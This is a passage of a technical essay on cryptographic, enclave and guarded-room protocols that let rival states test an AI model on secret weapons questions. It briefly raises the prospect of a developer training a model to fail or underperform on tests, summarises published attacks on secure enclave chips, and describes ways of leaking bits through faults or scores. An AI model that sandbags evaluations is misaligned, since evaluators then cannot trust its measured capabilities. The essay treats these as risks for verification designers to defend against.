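The tester can choose to use each question only once. In Trask and colleagues' 2026 pilot test of a Google model, the prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Once the tester retires such questions, a recorder gains nothing by decrypting them. But single use doesn't help with a weapons question, because its content is still dangerous after the question is retired.

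The tester can send a random sample of the weapons questions. If a model gets about half the questions right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of questions sent.

| Questions sent, out of 2,000 | Margin of error | Share exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 100% |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 20% |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 5% |

A test can also be small if it only has to find out whether a model ever does something. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI agreements between rival states, includes a table of sample sizes for random audits that also applies here. A sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of something that happens 1 percent of the time.

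The tester can also begin with questions that don't need to stay secret, such as published microbiology exams, and send the sensitive ones only if the model does well. A developer could get around this by training the model to fail the first stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the similar worry that developers might train models to underperform on particular tests. The tester should therefore send a few sensitive questions even if the model does poorly at first.

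### What the score gives away

A score out of 2,000 carries at most 11 bits of information, far too few to reveal a model whose seven billion 16-bit weights hold 112 billion bits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same argument about tests that output only "pass" or "fail". But a few bits can still matter, because a tester that fills its suite with variations on one question learns whether the model knows that one thing.

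The score can also reveal information about the questions. Suppose the developer submits a rigged model that answers only questions that mention anthrax. If the score is 140, the suite contains at least 140 such questions. The protocol can't prevent this, because the trusted referee would have announced the same number. The remedy is to give the score only to the tester, or to tell the developer only whether the model passed.

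Written answers reveal much more than a score. In the 2026 pilot, staff of the evaluation institute AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and graded them. Two thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to about 15 million bits, and if a state trained the model on weapons data, the answers themselves may be secret. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the protocol can compare the model's choices with the answer key and output only the total score.

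Failed runs can also leak information. The draft design notes that a party can trigger a fault on purpose to leak one bit, and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before someone investigates.

### Enclaves

Two published pilots have tested models inside secure enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first, which ran the small public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. It took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing, and the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. The second was the 2026 pilot with the reserve prompts. Both aimed to keep the two sides' data separate during the test, and neither write-up discusses what someone could do with a recording decades later.

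A recorder could keep the encrypted uploads. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the whole recording would fit on a phone. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that the key exchange is the weak point of such traffic, so the parties should use a post-quantum key exchange and encrypt the data with AES-256.

With that repair, enclaves come close to everlasting security. The enclave creates a fresh key pair when it starts, and the private key disappears when it shuts down. Someone who extracts the chip's permanent secrets in 2040 can't use them to open uploads from 2027, so the hardware only has to resist attack during the run.

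Two rival states may not be able to rely on that, however. The maker certifies the chip's identity, and Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can issue such a certificate can fake a report from an enclave that doesn't exist. A state with that power could trick the other side into uploading its secrets to an ordinary computer.

Researchers have also broken the chips themselves:

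- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from a generation of AMD server processors with software alone.
- In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers put a cheap device between a computer's memory and its processor and recovered keys from Intel and AMD systems. Neither company plans a fix, according to SC Media.
- *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its protected AI chips are meant to withstand.

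TEE.fail works because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that only new hardware can change this, and that closely guarded machines are harder to attack. A state that hosted the machine could also record the memory traffic and study its repetitions for years.

Software can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in one commercial system, eight of them serious. In one case, an insider could have added malicious code unnoticed because the system loaded settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the software. In the 2026 pilot, Google was the developer, ran the cloud and verified the chip's report, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. That arrangement may be reasonable between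 a company and an auditor, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept it.

### A jointly guarded room

The two states could instead bring the weights and the questions into one room, run the test there, and release only the score. Secrecy would then depend on guards, locked doors and destroying the hardware, and there would be no encrypted copy for anyone to attack later.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a related problem for decades. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both the host and the inspector have to trust the instrument that measures a warhead. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies its software. Only the host has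 a secret in a warhead inspection, but in a model test both sides do, so either side's equipment could steal from the other.

The draft design has parts that would suit a model test, although its author intended them for auditing records in a data center:

1. Data enters through one-way optical links, with a laser at one end and only a detector at the other.
2. Each side brings its own computer, and both run the same test. Neither has to trust the other's machine, because the results must agree.
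3. A splitter in the outgoing fiber gives each side a copy of everything that leaves.
4. The signal is converted from light to electricity and back, with random delays, so that nobody can hide a message in its timing or brightness.

Radio signals and power lines could also carry data out, so the room needs shielding and filters.

Afterwards the parties have to erase the machines. In the draft's method, they fill all the memory with random data and then query the machine to check that it holds that data, which proves there is no space left for anything else. The draft estimates that this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives. The proof only covers the memory that the inspectors know about, so for long-lived secrets it would be safer to crush all the hardware. A server with eight AI chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is cheap for a treaty.

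Taking a company's weights into a guarded site is not unusual within one country. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer on a classified network. For rivals, the hard part would be agreeing on the site and the guards.

### Clauses for an agreement

| Clause | Possible terms | Can the other side check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms and key sizes | AES-256, 256-bit wire keys, a named base OT for each role, no elliptic curves or RSA | Yes |
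| Outputs | One score per run, a yearly limit on runs, two faults before an inquiry | Yes |
| Retention | Each side erases its records within a day | No |
| Witnessed destruction | Both delegations crush the listed machines and drives | Yes, for listed items |
| Notice | Each side reports a weakened assumption within 30 days | Only if the weakness is public |

The retention clause is the weakest clause. The draft design assumes that a state won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Copying a transcript is practically undetectable, so no penalty will deter it. The clause is still worth having, because a party that does erase its records leaves nothing for a thief or a later government.

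Notice comes too late to protect past runs, but it can prevent the next one and give the owner time to limit the damage, for example by patching a software flaw described in a question.

A state that secretly finds an attack has a good reason not to report it. The agreement should therefore suspend testing automatically after certain public events, such as NIST withdrawing an algorithm. It should also let either side suspend testing without giving a reason, so that a state that secretly knows of a weakness can protect itself without revealing it.

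### First case: weapons questions and a commercial model

A state wants to test a rival's commercial model in 2027. It has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about weapons, and the questions must stay secret for 30 years. The model is about the size of Llama2-7B, and its weights need protection for three years.

The questions and answer key must stay secret until 2057 and the weights until 2030. If the tester accepts a 5 percent chance that the questions are exposed over the whole period, the yearly chance must stay below about 1 in 585. That limit rules out elliptic curves, RSA and structured lattices for the questions, and makes plain LWE doubtful. Structured lattices are good enough for the weights.

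The tester takes the better-protected role at every step. The developer encrypts its weights, and the tester computes on the encrypted weights, adding flooding noise and statistically random encryptions of zero. In the nonlinear steps, the tester is the garbler and the OT-extension sender.

**Base OTs.** With FrodoKEM, the secrecy of the tester's offset would depend on plain LWE until 2057. Running Brakerski and Döttling's OT in reverse hides the offset statistically, so only the developer's side depends on LWE. Each reversed transfer carries one bit, so 256 base OTs with 256-bit seeds take 65,536 transfers. Even at a megabyte each, these would add only 66 gigabytes.

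The two recordings then look like this:

| Who keeps it | Messages | What protects the secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Results of the tester's computation on the weights | Noise and random zeros (statistical) |
| Developer | Garbled tables and OT-extension messages | AES-256, hash function, 256-bit search |
| Developer | Base OT messages | Statistical hiding |
| Tester | Encrypted weights, about 380 gigabytes | Ring-LWE |
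| Tester | The developer's OT choices | Plain LWE, seed generator |

**Output.** Only the tester learns the score.

**Data and time.** At the rate Rajore and colleagues measured, processing 2,000 items sends 77 terabytes and takes about seven hours. Longer keys could double the traffic to 154 terabytes, which takes 34 hours to send at 10 gigabits a second. Nobody appears to have built this exact combination, and checks against cheating would slow it further, so a cautious plan would allow a week. A model a hundred times larger would need about 140 days at the same speed, so the guarded room would be the better choice.

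As a fallback, if someone weakens AES-256 or LWE before the run, the two states can switch to matched random numbers dealt by a machine they build together. These numbers protect both secrets statistically. Each state needs about 30 terabytes of them, or 120 terabytes with a fourfold allowance for the model's other nonlinear steps.

The questions would still be exposed if someone found a serious weakness in AES-256 or the hash function by 2057, or a programming mistake that the recorder could exploit. I worry more about the tester's staff, who will hold the same questions in readable form for 30 years.

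### The wrong choice, and how a reviewer finds it

A designer might easily make the developer the garbler, because it has the bigger data center, and the tester the evaluator. The library's default base OT is Chou and Orlandi's. The design document accurately lists AES-256, 256-bit wire keys and a post-quantum encrypted line.

A reviewer can find the mistake without reading most of the code:

1. Write down the longest-lived secret and its date, which are the questions and 2057.
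2. Find out who evaluates. The tester does, so its inputs are the choices in the OT extension.
3. Find the base OT as well as the extension method. Here it uses an elliptic curve.
4. Ask whose secret one discrete logarithm would open. It opens the choices of the extension receiver, which here are the tester's questions.

Changing only the base OT or only the roles doesn't fix the problem:

| Base OT | Tester evaluates | Tester garbles |
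| --- | --- | --- |
| Elliptic curve | Questions depend on the curve | Weights depend on the curve |
| ML-KEM | Questions depend on structured lattices | Questions and weights both depend on structured lattices |
| Reversed OT from plain LWE | Questions depend on plain LWE | Questions depend on a 256-bit search, weights on plain LWE |

Only the last cell meets both deadlines comfortably.

### Second case: long-lived weights and disposable questions

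Now suppose the weights must stay secret for 15 years, until 2042, because they could reveal the developer's training methods. The tester has 1,000 new coding questions that it doesn't mind losing.

Reusing the first design would be a mistake, because the tester would hold all the weights encrypted under ring-LWE for 15 years. Swapping the roles would fix that, but the questions are disposable, so the parties can instead use the earlier test with public questions, in which the developer never sends the weights in any form. The developer commits to its weights, sees the questions and proves its score with a statistical zero-knowledge argument. If the developer also commits to each answer, the tester can ask for a separate proof of each one.

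**Data and time.** The draft design cites 803 GPU-seconds for one such proof with zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a thousand proofs take 223 GPU-hours, or a little over two hours on a hundred GPUs. The draft extrapolates that a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as long per proof, so the same GPUs would take 22 hours. The tester could save time by demanding proofs for only 300 of the thousand answers, picked at random. This would catch a developer that faked ten answers about 97 percent of the time. Even at ten megabytes per proof, a thousand proofs would total ten gigabytes.

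zkLLM requires the architecture to be public. The tester also needs to check what stops a false proof. If that depends on a 256-bit curve, a developer that can already break the curve could prove any score it liked. A system based on hash functions would avoid this, though its speed may differ.

If the tester wants to hide the questions during the run, or distrusts the proof system, the parties can fall back on the first design with every role reversed. The tester encrypts its questions, and the developer computes on them and garbles the circuits. A thousand items would require transferring up to 77 terabytes, which would take up to 17 hours at 10 gigabits a second. The secrecy of the weights would then depend on the difficulty of a 256-bit search, which should protect them until 2042.

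**Remaining risk.** The proofs hide the weights only if the developer used physically random numbers. The scores from a monthly test would leak at most 1,800 bits over 15 years, and the developer can read the questions and object if they repeatedly target one fact. A thief is more likely to get the weights from the developer's servers than from the recording.

The tester's problem is different because the proof shows only that the committed model produced the score, and the developer may have committed to a weaker model than the one it uses. To rule that out, the tester would have to check the deployed model against the same commitment, which requires access to the developer's data centers.
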